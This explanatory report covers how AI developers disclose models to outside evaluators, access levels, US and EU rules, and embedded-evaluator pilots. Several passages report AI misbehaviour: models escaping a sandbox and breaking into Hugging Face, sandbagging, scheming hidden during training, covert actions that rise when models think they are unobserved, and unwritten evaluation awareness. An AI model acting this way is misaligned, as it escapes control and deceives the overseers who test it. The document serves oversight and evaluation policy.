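# Staged disclosure of AI capabilities and risks to evaluators, and where sequential evaluation fails

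## What is staged disclosure, and why reveal a model in steps?

Staged disclosure means revealing an AI model, and information about its risks, to outside evaluators in steps. These evaluators are people or organisations that test the model or check the developer's claims about it. They include government bodies like the UK's AI Security Institute and nonprofits like METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. The developers are the few companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and they mostly decide how much an evaluator gets to see.

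In a typical sequence, the company's staff first test a new model for skills such as breaking into computers or troubleshooting laboratory work on pathogens. The company then gives an outside group access through an interface, so the group can send in text and read the replies while the model stays on the company's servers. This access can be brief. Before OpenAI released its Astra model in 2026, SecureBio had agreed to five business days of testing and got four, according to KPBS's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Next the company may supply a version without the public model's trained refusals or safety filters, which developers usually call "helpful-only". Evaluators need this version because a model's refusal to answer a question about a virus doesn't show whether it could have answered.

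Evaluators receive documents after they have had access to the model. In early 2026 Anthropic gave METR its unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) published a review of both Anthropic's argument and the redactions in the public version. The last step gives evaluators physical access to the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by October 2026 six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Outsiders with this kind of access are called embedded evaluators.

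Real cases don't always follow a neat sequence. METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for about a year before its staff got desks there. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR also studied how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, with access to training and computing data, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that this study began before the embedded arrangement and is separate from it. So it is better to define a stage by what the evaluator may see, use and ask, and for how long, than by its position in a sequence.

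### What the developer discloses, and who learns of it

The word "access" often covers several different things. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide it into access to the model, information about the model, and time.

Evaluators can have three levels of access to the model. With black-box access, an evaluator can send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes out before its answer. Grey-box access adds some intermediate signals, such as the probability the model gave to each word it might have written next, and often the option to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the evaluator's own examples. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and the activations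 (the values the model computes internally on the way to an answer). Access to a rail-free version still counts as black-box because it doesn't let the evaluator see any further inside the model.

Information covers training data, the way the developer sets up the model for its users, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards. A developer can disclose each of these more or less completely. For internal test results, it can give a yes-or-no assurance, describe its methods and margins of error, or share full reports with transcripts. OpenAI once gave METR a yes-or-no assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. This was somewhat useful, but METR could not check it without more information.

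Outside evaluators also need time and conversation with the developer. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, and that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or re-run failed ones. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, it read the drafts, followed up on their arguments, and obtained more non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. METR notes that both the report and the review changed several times as a result.

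An evaluator can get plenty of one of these three and too little of another. An evaluator who receives the weights for three days has little chance to use them, because fine-tuning and studying activations are slow. An evaluator who has every document but no model can check whether the developer's reasoning is coherent, but has to take the measurements on trust.

Disclosure also has a second stage, in which the evaluator passes some of what the developer revealed to governments or the public. The evaluator can see far more than it publishes. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR their most capable internal models, raw chains of thought and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved what could be made public, and METR then wrote the public report. Many agreements also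 include a redaction right, which lets the developer remove material from what the evaluator publishes. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic used this right to cut a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its study of the company's research speed, although METR could state its main conclusions freely and say that the cuts had taken place.

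Staged disclosure differs from staged release, in which users rather than evaluators get a model in steps. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way in 2019, beginning with the smallest version in February and ending with the largest in November. Staged release lets a developer learn from what users do, but only once the model is out. Staged disclosure that starts before release aims to find problems while the developer can still delay or change the model.

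### Capabilities, tests and gates

Some evaluations measure what a model can do, and others measure what it tends to do. A model that can write working attack code on request has a capability. If it also attacks a server when a user has asked it only to fix a bug, it has a tendency to use that capability. Developers may block requests to limit misuse of a capability, but hold back or retrain a model that misbehaves unprompted. A rail-free version is good for measuring capability but rather poor for measuring tendency, because it lacks some of the training that shapes the public model's behaviour.

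To find a model's capabilities, evaluators have to draw them out, which is called elicitation. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists the usual methods: better prompts, adjusted settings, fine-tuning, ways around the safeguards, and scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools or work through a task in many steps. The institute admitted that it was still far from being able to claim that it could draw out everything a well-motivated user might. A hidden capability is one that such a user could draw out but the test did not reveal. The cause may be a clumsy prompt or a missing tool, or it may be sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test.

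A test result gives only a lower bound on a model's ability. Suppose an evaluator gives a model a hundred attempts at a hacking exercise. One properly scored success shows that the model can do the exercise, but a hundred failures show only that it did not succeed in those attempts, with those prompts and tools and no further training. It might still succeed if someone later tried a different prompt, tool or training run. Positive results can mislead too, but that problem is easier to fix. If evaluators use the same tasks to improve their prompts and to score the model, they will overestimate its ability, so the institute keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

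The model that evaluators test may also differ from the one that is released. Developers save versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and an evaluator who tests before release often gets one of these. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change significantly within a 20-day evaluation. A longer evaluation allows deeper testing, but the version tested may not be the one released.

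Finally, a gate is a point at which a test result decides whether the next test, or the next step towards release, takes place. The AI Security Institute's pilot scheme had gates between three tiers:

| Tier | What it involves | Time for the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting |
| Standard | Hand-crafted elicitation, new attack strategies, some probing by experts | One to two weeks |
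| Elevated | Full expert probing, and possibly trials of how much the model helps people | Several weeks |

A worrying or surprising result at one tier triggered the next. This saves effort, but the weak point is the light tier, whose results determine whether anyone runs the better tests. The AI Security Institute describes this tier as having low accuracy and giving low confidence that it has found the most advanced capabilities. The institute also listed the possibility of false negatives at lower tiers (cases in which a capability exists and the test misses it) as an open scientific question.

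### Reasons for going in steps

Theft is the most serious worry. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model and can train away its refusals. Deeper access makes theft easier even without a break-in. Charnock and colleagues explain that word probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and that a skilled attacker might recover internal parameters from activations and gradients (the signals that steer training). Attackers also target evaluators. In March 2026 attackers stole a METR key for public models and ran up substantial charges on it. In May others probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had accidentally exposed. METR (2026) believes that the attackers got no sensitive information and describes both incidents as near-misses. The theft of a key to an unreleased version without guardrails would have been much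 worse.

Companies also want to protect trade secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists information about computing and training as commercially sensitive. An evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. McCandlish gave a safety reason for the redactions in METR's study, arguing that an account of exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research would show others how to speed up theirs. The argument is fair, but it also suits a company with competitors, and an outsider cannot easily tell how much each motive influenced the redactions.

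Some evidence is itself dangerous to share. A full transcript of a biology test may contain details about particular pathogens, and a thorough report on safeguards comes close to explaining how to get past them.

The remaining reasons are limits on staff and time, which affect both developers and evaluators. Developers have to find staff to supervise the work, and a long evaluation may hold up a release. KPBS reports that Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, puts the number of evaluators at a few dozen organisations worldwide. That is far too few to run a full white-box study of every checkpoint. Starting with quick tests and going deeper where something looks wrong is a sensible way to ration expert time.

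Charnock and colleagues think companies can likely deal with most of these problems. Evaluators could run deep tests through an interface that never releases the weights, or on site, with accounts that expire and logs of what they opened. Much of the support for this comes from practice in other industries, and they concede that some of the privacy-preserving tools are not yet efficient enough for large-scale use. Embedding evaluators inside the company is a simpler technical option, since the sensitive information stays there. Even with embedded evaluators, Anthropic keeps customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture off limits.

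### The case against holding steps back

Evaluators reply that every step a developer withholds leaves some claim unchecked. In an early example, the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested GPT-4 before its launch in 2023. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a passage saying that the group would still need to test the final deployed version, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reach "a reliable judgment" of the launched model's risky capabilities.

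More access has changed what evaluators are willing to say. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) credits the depth of access and breadth of analysis in its Frontier Risk Report for letting it bound risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. METR wrote the progress report for its supporters and has an interest in deeper access, so this claim should be discounted somewhat. But access has also led METR to disagree with Anthropic, which provided it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and much other internal data. The review agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but adds that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

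Disclosure is hardest when the information a company wants to keep secret is also evidence about risk. How a company trains its models is valuable to its rivals, and it also bears on how dangerous the next model will be. According to CNA, a person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and companies described this overlap as a key sticking point. The two sides agree on some of the facts but disagree about whether the benefits of more access outweigh the drawbacks. McCandlish himself said that reviewers form a clearer picture the more access they have, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

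Fear of theft is a good reason to keep a model's weights on the company's servers, but it does little to explain a four-day test, since longer access through the same interface exposes little more. Short test windows seem to result more from release schedules and the companies' leverage over evaluators. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told KPBS that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

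Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not generally make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that the science of measuring loss-of-control risk is young. If she is right, giving evaluators more access does not by itself produce a checked claim. Someone must first state the claim precisely enough that an evaluator could find it false.

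Any sequence of this kind raises the questions of what evaluators can establish about a model at each step and what they can still miss after all the steps.

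## Who sees what, and when, in 2026?

Most of a developer's legal duties in 2026 concern documents. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each adopted rules requiring large developers to write down how they manage severe risks, and to publish part of this or send it to officials. With a partial exception in Europe, outsiders can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, and the terms vary by evaluator.

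### Inside the company

A company's own staff run the first tests. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, says staff usually assess first whether the model has a dangerous capability, and then whether the company's safeguards reduce the risk enough. Outsiders can help with either assessment "where appropriate".

Companies keep the same discretion in their own safety policies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes the relevant wording. Anthropic's policy provides for tests by external parties "as appropriate", Google DeepMind's uses the same phrase, and OpenAI's promises work with third parties "when available and feasible". A company could comply with any of these policies without showing a particular model to any external party.

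Meanwhile, staff may already be using the model to write code, run experiments, or train and monitor other models. Outside testing is usually prompted by plans for a public release, so a model kept for internal use may get none. Internal models can still do harm outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal test escaped their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

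California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers this stage. It requires a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The officials don't get the model, and the company's summary of its own findings gives them little basis for judging whether the assessment was any good.

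### Testing before release

METR's record shows how much private evaluators depend on companies' cooperation. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR produced twelve of them in partnership with the model's developer, either OpenAI or Anthropic. It produced the other three without company involvement, on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which publish weights for anyone to download. Google's models don't appear on the list, although METR has piloted broader risk assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR accepts no payment for this work, but companies have given it access and free use of their models.

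Most evaluators at this point have access to a checkpoint for days or a few weeks, and METR and SecureBio have sometimes had versions without guardrails. SecureBio, which tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, follows principles that build on AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard terms for outside evaluations. A shared standard gives evaluators more bargaining power, but no company has to accept it.

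OpenAI says it uses outside assessors partly to guard against "self-confirmation", the risk that a company's own tests will confirm what it already believes. This is a sound reason for outside testing, but the protection is weaker when the company decides which version the assessors test, with which tools and for how long.

The UK government also tests models through its AI Security Institute, and the US government does so through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both institutes rely on agreements with companies. In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. These agreements let the government test models but gave it no power to block them. The Trump administration has since encouraged companies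 to police themselves on safety, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

Public and private evaluators also have ties to each other. METR is a partner of the UK institute, belongs to a consortium run by the US standards institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI for the European Commission. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* names the UK institute among METR's funders. These ties spread scarce expertise, but they also mean that a METR review and a government test of the same model are not fully independent of each other.

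The European Union comes closest to requiring outside tests. Its AI Act places binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. Under Appendix 3.5 of the code's safety and security chapter, signatories must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. A signatory can skip the outside test if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. Only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist worldwide, so companies could plausibly use the second exception. A company can also decline to sign the code and show compliance with the Act in another way.

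### What officials and the public can read

Signatories of the European code also send the AI Office a report on each model's risk assessment and safeguards, generally by the time they put the model on the market. The AI Office therefore sees more than the public does, but the report is the company's own account and usually arrives when the model is about to reach users.

The public learns about a new model's tests and safeguards mainly from its system card, which the developer publishes with the model. Companies began publishing system cards voluntarily, but California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a similar report when they release a new frontier model. In it, they must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so, though having to disclose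 this may embarrass it into arranging some outside testing.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety protocols. Neither state gives outside evaluators a right to test a model.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of safeguards. From 2028, they must also hire a third party each year to independently audit their compliance. This is the firmest requirement for outside scrutiny in any of the American laws. But the auditor checks whether the company followed the law, not what its models can do, so a company that carefully documented weak tests might pass.

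Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which argue that the risk from its current models is acceptable, and gives fuller versions to outside reviewers such as METR. These reviews can take months. On 8 May, METR (2026) published its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report, and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, SecureBio was still reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons in mid-October. A review that arrives months after a report can improve the next one, but it comes after the company has already acted on the report it covers.

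### After release

Once a model is public, evaluators can test it without the developer's permission, and METR occasionally does so on its own initiative. But they get the version with safeguards on, so they still need the developer's help to measure what the model can do without them, unless the developer has published the weights.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives two good reasons to test a released model again. The developer may change the system, for example by adding web search, allowing longer inputs or letting customers fine-tune the model. Or someone outside the company may find a better way to use the model or get past its safeguards. In both cases, an earlier test may no longer describe what users can do, even if the weights haven't changed. AISI's other trigger for testing is a model that beats the previous best on general benchmarks, which can happen during training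 as well as after release.

State law covers incidents at this stage. SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to California within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's limit will be 72 hours. Through these reports, officials learn about failures that the company has noticed.

### The promise of embedded evaluators

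None of this gave outsiders a regular view of how companies use and control their own models. Two small trials in 2026 tested whether evaluators could get one by working inside the company. According to Charnock and colleagues, one METR employee spent three weeks in March attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. In July and August, METR and another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the team initially had two days, and OpenAI then invited it back twice, for a total of six days. The investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

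The chief executives then made larger promises. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models, with embedded evaluators as the first step of his plan, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. He committed Anthropic to this step whether or not others followed. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised independent evaluators employee-like access as well. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

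Later that month Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and a company could "partner" with an evaluator while showing it little. Altman's promise was more demanding because it set a level of access that outsiders could later compare with the actual terms.

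Three groups have proposed what those terms should be. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories, sets five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent of the company and keep editorial control.
- Companies should embed several organisations with different views and expertise.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms.
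- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions.
- Evaluators should have access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees.

Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the policy research institute GovAI, go into more practical detail. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, focuses on timing and argues that outsiders should examine a model while the company is still training it.

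### How the published terms compare

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to the proposals on access. Anthropic's staff may share information with the six METR employees as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026). The Forum would exempt only sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. Anthropic also excludes legally privileged material and model architecture, although Clubic reports that it generally tries to share architecture, after internal approval, when a question requires it. METR keeps the six apart from its other researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

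Anthropic gives evaluators one of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. The middle tier gives evaluators more information and lets them publish without approval, subject to limited redactions. The top tier adds employee-like access, which only METR has. Anthropic has said that it may expand SecureBio's rights after the current review, so the lower tiers may turn out to be a probation period.

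OpenAI began with principles. On 22 September, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported, it published four areas for assessment and seven principles, including time for the company to fix findings before evaluators publish them. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* describes the four areas:

- the company's arguments that training and deployment are safe
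- its critical safeguards
- dangerous capabilities, such as those relevant to biological weapons or self-improvement
- serious incidents in which models acted against their developers' intentions

This scope is in some respects wider than the minimum that Charnock and colleagues propose, which covers the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls on them, and model alignment. But OpenAI promised only access that was proportionate and within legal, security and intellectual-property limits. Charnock and colleagues would have the company give evaluators whatever they request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should tell them.

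The actual agreements followed on 16 November, when OpenAI named four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a separate task:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, whether tests can bring such behaviour out, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether anyone would detect the reasoning behind it.
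- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the phase of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI also intends to have METR assess its monitoring.
- **Transluce** has six weeks on site. Its staff will review how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a reward without properly doing the task), as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
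- **Goodfire** will study the internal workings of models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, though it will also publish some.

These people can see material that pre-release testers normally can't, including source code, training data and intermediate checkpoints. The pilots also cover training, as Apollo had urged. Apollo argues that testing the final checkpoint will not be enough to assess scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while covertly pursuing a different goal, because scheming might appear partway through training and then become invisible. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run.

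But the assessors have less access than an employee does. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's scope would be narrower than METR had proposed. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. The Forum's letter, by contrast, calls for candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff, and METR had asked in October for private interviews.

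OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. This is a fair defence of a pilot, but Altman had promised employee-like access, and employees can hear their colleagues' concerns without asking permission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, largely agrees. He welcomes the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but concludes that the terms fall short of the pledge. He also notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

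The two companies also differ on duration. Amodei committed Anthropic to an ongoing arrangement, in contrast to OpenAI's pilots of six weeks and four months. Anthropic's commitment is closer to what Charnock and colleagues recommend, which is continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter, plus targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes. Where that isn't yet feasible, they would accept periodic reviews of flexible length as a stopgap. Continuity matters because companies keep changing their models, monitors and permissions, so even a thorough review soon goes out of date.

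Evaluators also need a way to escalate serious concerns. The Forum wants them to have prompt and unfiltered communication with company boards. Charnock and colleagues propose that a named senior employee answer for the company's response, that unresolved concerns go to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and that the most serious eventually go to government. OpenAI's protocols cover oversight and dispute resolution. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, which gives it some leverage, but publishing is a clumsy way to handle an urgent problem, especially one whose details are dangerous to reveal.

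Independence is a weak point for both companies because each chooses its own evaluators. METR is funded by donations, and Anthropic's stated requirements rule out evaluators that hold its equity or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic also plans to use Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least a billion dollars to developing new safeguards. The Forum's letter would exclude an embedded evaluator that does other significant commercial business with the company, so it is hard to see how Accenture could qualify. Faculty's role is at an early stage, and Faculty does not have the access METR has. At OpenAI, the doubtful case is Goodfire, whose work Mowshowitz thinks looks much like contracting. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the firm.

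Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but concedes the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners. Charnock and colleagues point out that an embedded evaluator may uncover something embarrassing or legally damaging, so under a voluntary scheme the companies that let evaluators in take on risks that the others avoid. They still think the benefits substantially outweigh the drawbacks, partly because finding a weakness early does less damage than an incident. But the incentive problem they describe is a strong argument for requiring access by law, since a company has less reason to volunteer the more it has to hide.

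At the end of November 2026, the arrangements stood as follows:

| Stage | Recipient | Content | Timing | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | Company staff, and outsiders by invitation | Checkpoints, test results, safeguards | During training and before release | Voluntary for outside access |
| Internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Summary of the company's assessments of catastrophic risk | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Required by SB 53 |
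| Private pre-release tests | Evaluators such as METR and SecureBio | Model through an interface, sometimes without safeguards | Usually days or a few weeks | Voluntary in the US; expected of signatories to the EU code, with exceptions |
| Government tests | UK AI Security Institute, US CAISI | Access agreed with the company | Before or after release | Voluntary agreements |
| Report to the regulator | European AI Office | Company's report on the model's risks and safeguards | Generally by market launch | Expected of signatories to the EU code |
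| Public release documents | Everyone | System card or similar report | At release | Required in California |
| Risk reports | Everyone, with fuller versions for chosen reviewers | Company's case that risk is acceptable | Periodic; outside reviews can take months | Voluntary outside review |
| Incident reports | State officials | Account of a serious safety incident | 15 days in California, or 24 hours if life is in danger; 72 hours in New York | Required in California; in New York from 2027 |
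| Compliance audit | Independent auditor | Evidence that the company met its legal duties | Every year from 2028 | Required by Illinois's SB 315 |
| Embedded assessment | METR at Anthropic; Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal systems, documents and some contact with staff | Ongoing at Anthropic; pilots at OpenAI, including one of six weeks and one of four months | Voluntary pledges and contracts |

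## What can each level of access establish?

A failed test on a model's outputs can have many explanations, and evaluators want deeper access mainly to rule some of them out. The European code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to fill the gap, each combining access to the model, information about it, and time.

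| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Outputs, written reasoning, checkpoints, a rail-free version, and the option to switch safety filters off | Minimal | At least 20 business days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | All of AL1, plus word probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, fine-tuning, and the safety filters' responses | Substantial | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in capability |
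| AL3 | All of AL2, plus activations, gradients, freer fine-tuning, and the safety filters themselves | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

Charnock and colleagues match these levels to three standards in the code: best practice, the state of the art, and "more innovative" processes, though they concede that others could read the code differently. AL1 is meant to be the minimum, but many real tests fall below it. For example, SecureBio had four days with Astra, a fifth of the time AL1 calls for. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible for companies. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a model with private weights. OpenAI's later pilot with Goodfire is a step toward such testing.

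Each level bundles together several kinds of access, which answer different questions.

### Outputs and word probabilities

An evaluator who sees only a model's outputs can find out whether it does a task when prompted in a particular way. This is enough to find obvious dangers and some ways around the safeguards. But evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so the results depend heavily on which prompts they choose. Charnock and colleagues add that black-box methods have been unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

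Successful results also need careful interpretation. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told the American broadcaster NPR that it is very hard to know whether results mean much outside the settings evaluators tested. The problem is worse for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. In *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues advise evaluators to read the whole record of what an agent did, because it may have reached the right result by a shortcut. They also warn that skill in the laboratory may not carry over to real use. In one METR trial, software developers who used AI tools took longer to finish their tasks, contrary to expectations.

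Access to outputs alone carries the smallest security risk, but the risk isn't zero. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that people have used ordinary interfaces to work out a model's characteristics, extract its training data, and train other models on its answers.

Word probabilities let an evaluator measure rare answers without waiting for them to appear. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a dangerous question once in 10,000 attempts. A hundred attempts will miss it 99% of the time, but an evaluator who knows which answer to look for can read its probability directly. Evaluators also need fewer samples for a precise result, which helps when a test lasts only a few days. The method is less useful for long tasks, which a model can complete in many ways, and a low probability after one prompt doesn't rule out a higher one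 after a different prompt. A developer that shares these probabilities also risks exposing the model's size and architecture.

### Written reasoning

A model's written reasoning helps explain its failures. If the model writes that it shouldn't help with a request, the evaluator knows it refused. If it tries several sensible approaches and gets each one wrong, it more likely lacks the skill.

The reasoning can also include remarks that the model may be in a test. According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), such remarks appeared during evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark. Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model to test whether these remarks affect behaviour. Removing passages about being evaluated raised o3's rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting them lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.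 An evaluator who only counted covert actions in tests would therefore probably have underestimated how often they occur elsewhere. This kind of experiment requires permission to edit the reasoning, which standard black-box access doesn't include.

A model may also leave its motive out of its reasoning. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted known biases in models and set an AI auditor to find them. When the auditor had only black-box tools, it tended to succeed more on models whose reasoning openly used the bias more often (a correlation of 0.79). Reading the reasoning is therefore a good way to catch a motive that the model writes down, but finding none there is weak evidence that the motive is absent.

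The new security risk is mostly commercial. Other developers can already train models on a rival's answers, and the full reasoning is probably better training data.

### Rail-free versions and fine-tuning

With a version of the model that has no guardrails, evaluators can largely rule out trained refusals as the reason it fails a task, though weak prompting or sandbagging could still explain the failure. Evaluators can also measure how much protection the safety filters add by switching them on and off.

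Apollo argues that these versions can also expose tendencies towards deception or power-seeking that safety training has suppressed but not removed. This is plausible, but such a finding mainly shows how much the developer relies on safety training. The security risk is clearer, and Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a rail-free version to help with a cyberattack.

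Permission to fine-tune lets evaluators test what the model could do after further training. This matters most when users will be able to train the model themselves, because its developer either publishes the weights or sells fine-tuning as a service. Charnock and colleagues say that fine-tuning gives a more reliable estimate of the upper limit of a model's abilities.

Fine-tuning still gives only an estimate. A failed attempt might have worked with other examples or a longer training run, and a successful one may have taught the model a skill rather than uncovered one. This distinction may hardly matter to a company worried about misuse, if attackers could get similar training examples. It matters more to an evaluator who wants to know whether the model was sandbagging. The training examples, and any ways around safeguards that the evaluator discovers, would help an attacker if they leaked.

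### Weights and activations

White-box access lets evaluators look for information that doesn't appear in a model's output. One common tool is a probe, a small program trained to recognise a pattern in the model's activations, such as one that accompanies a lie. Another is steering, in which evaluators strengthen or suppress a pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Anthropic has used both on its own models. Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning showed evaluation awareness 0.8% of the time, while Anthropic's analysis of its activations found unwritten awareness 6.5% of the time. Using a newer method that translates activations into text, Anthropic found that 16% of the resulting explanations showed signs of awareness that the model had not written down. When the company suppressed the activation patterns associated with this awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some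 forms of misaligned behaviour became somewhat more common. If Anthropic read the activations correctly, these figures suggest that written reasoning can omit most of a model's evaluation awareness.

With deeper access, evaluators can also alter the model's activations or weights to see whether a hidden ability or behaviour emerges. Charnock and colleagues report that white-box methods have been the most useful for uncovering harmful behaviour and possible sandbagging in models with public weights. But when evaluators find nothing with these methods, they may have looked for the wrong pattern.

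This access carries the greatest risk of theft, which companies can reduce by keeping the weights on their own servers.

### Training data and internal results

Documents help evaluators decide what to test and whether the company's own tests were any good. Charnock and colleagues grade them as follows:

| Subject | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Topics left out, potentially dangerous topics included, subjects covered in safety training | Share of potentially dangerous data, and estimates of how much got past the filters | Detailed composition, methods of selection, and supervised searches of the data |
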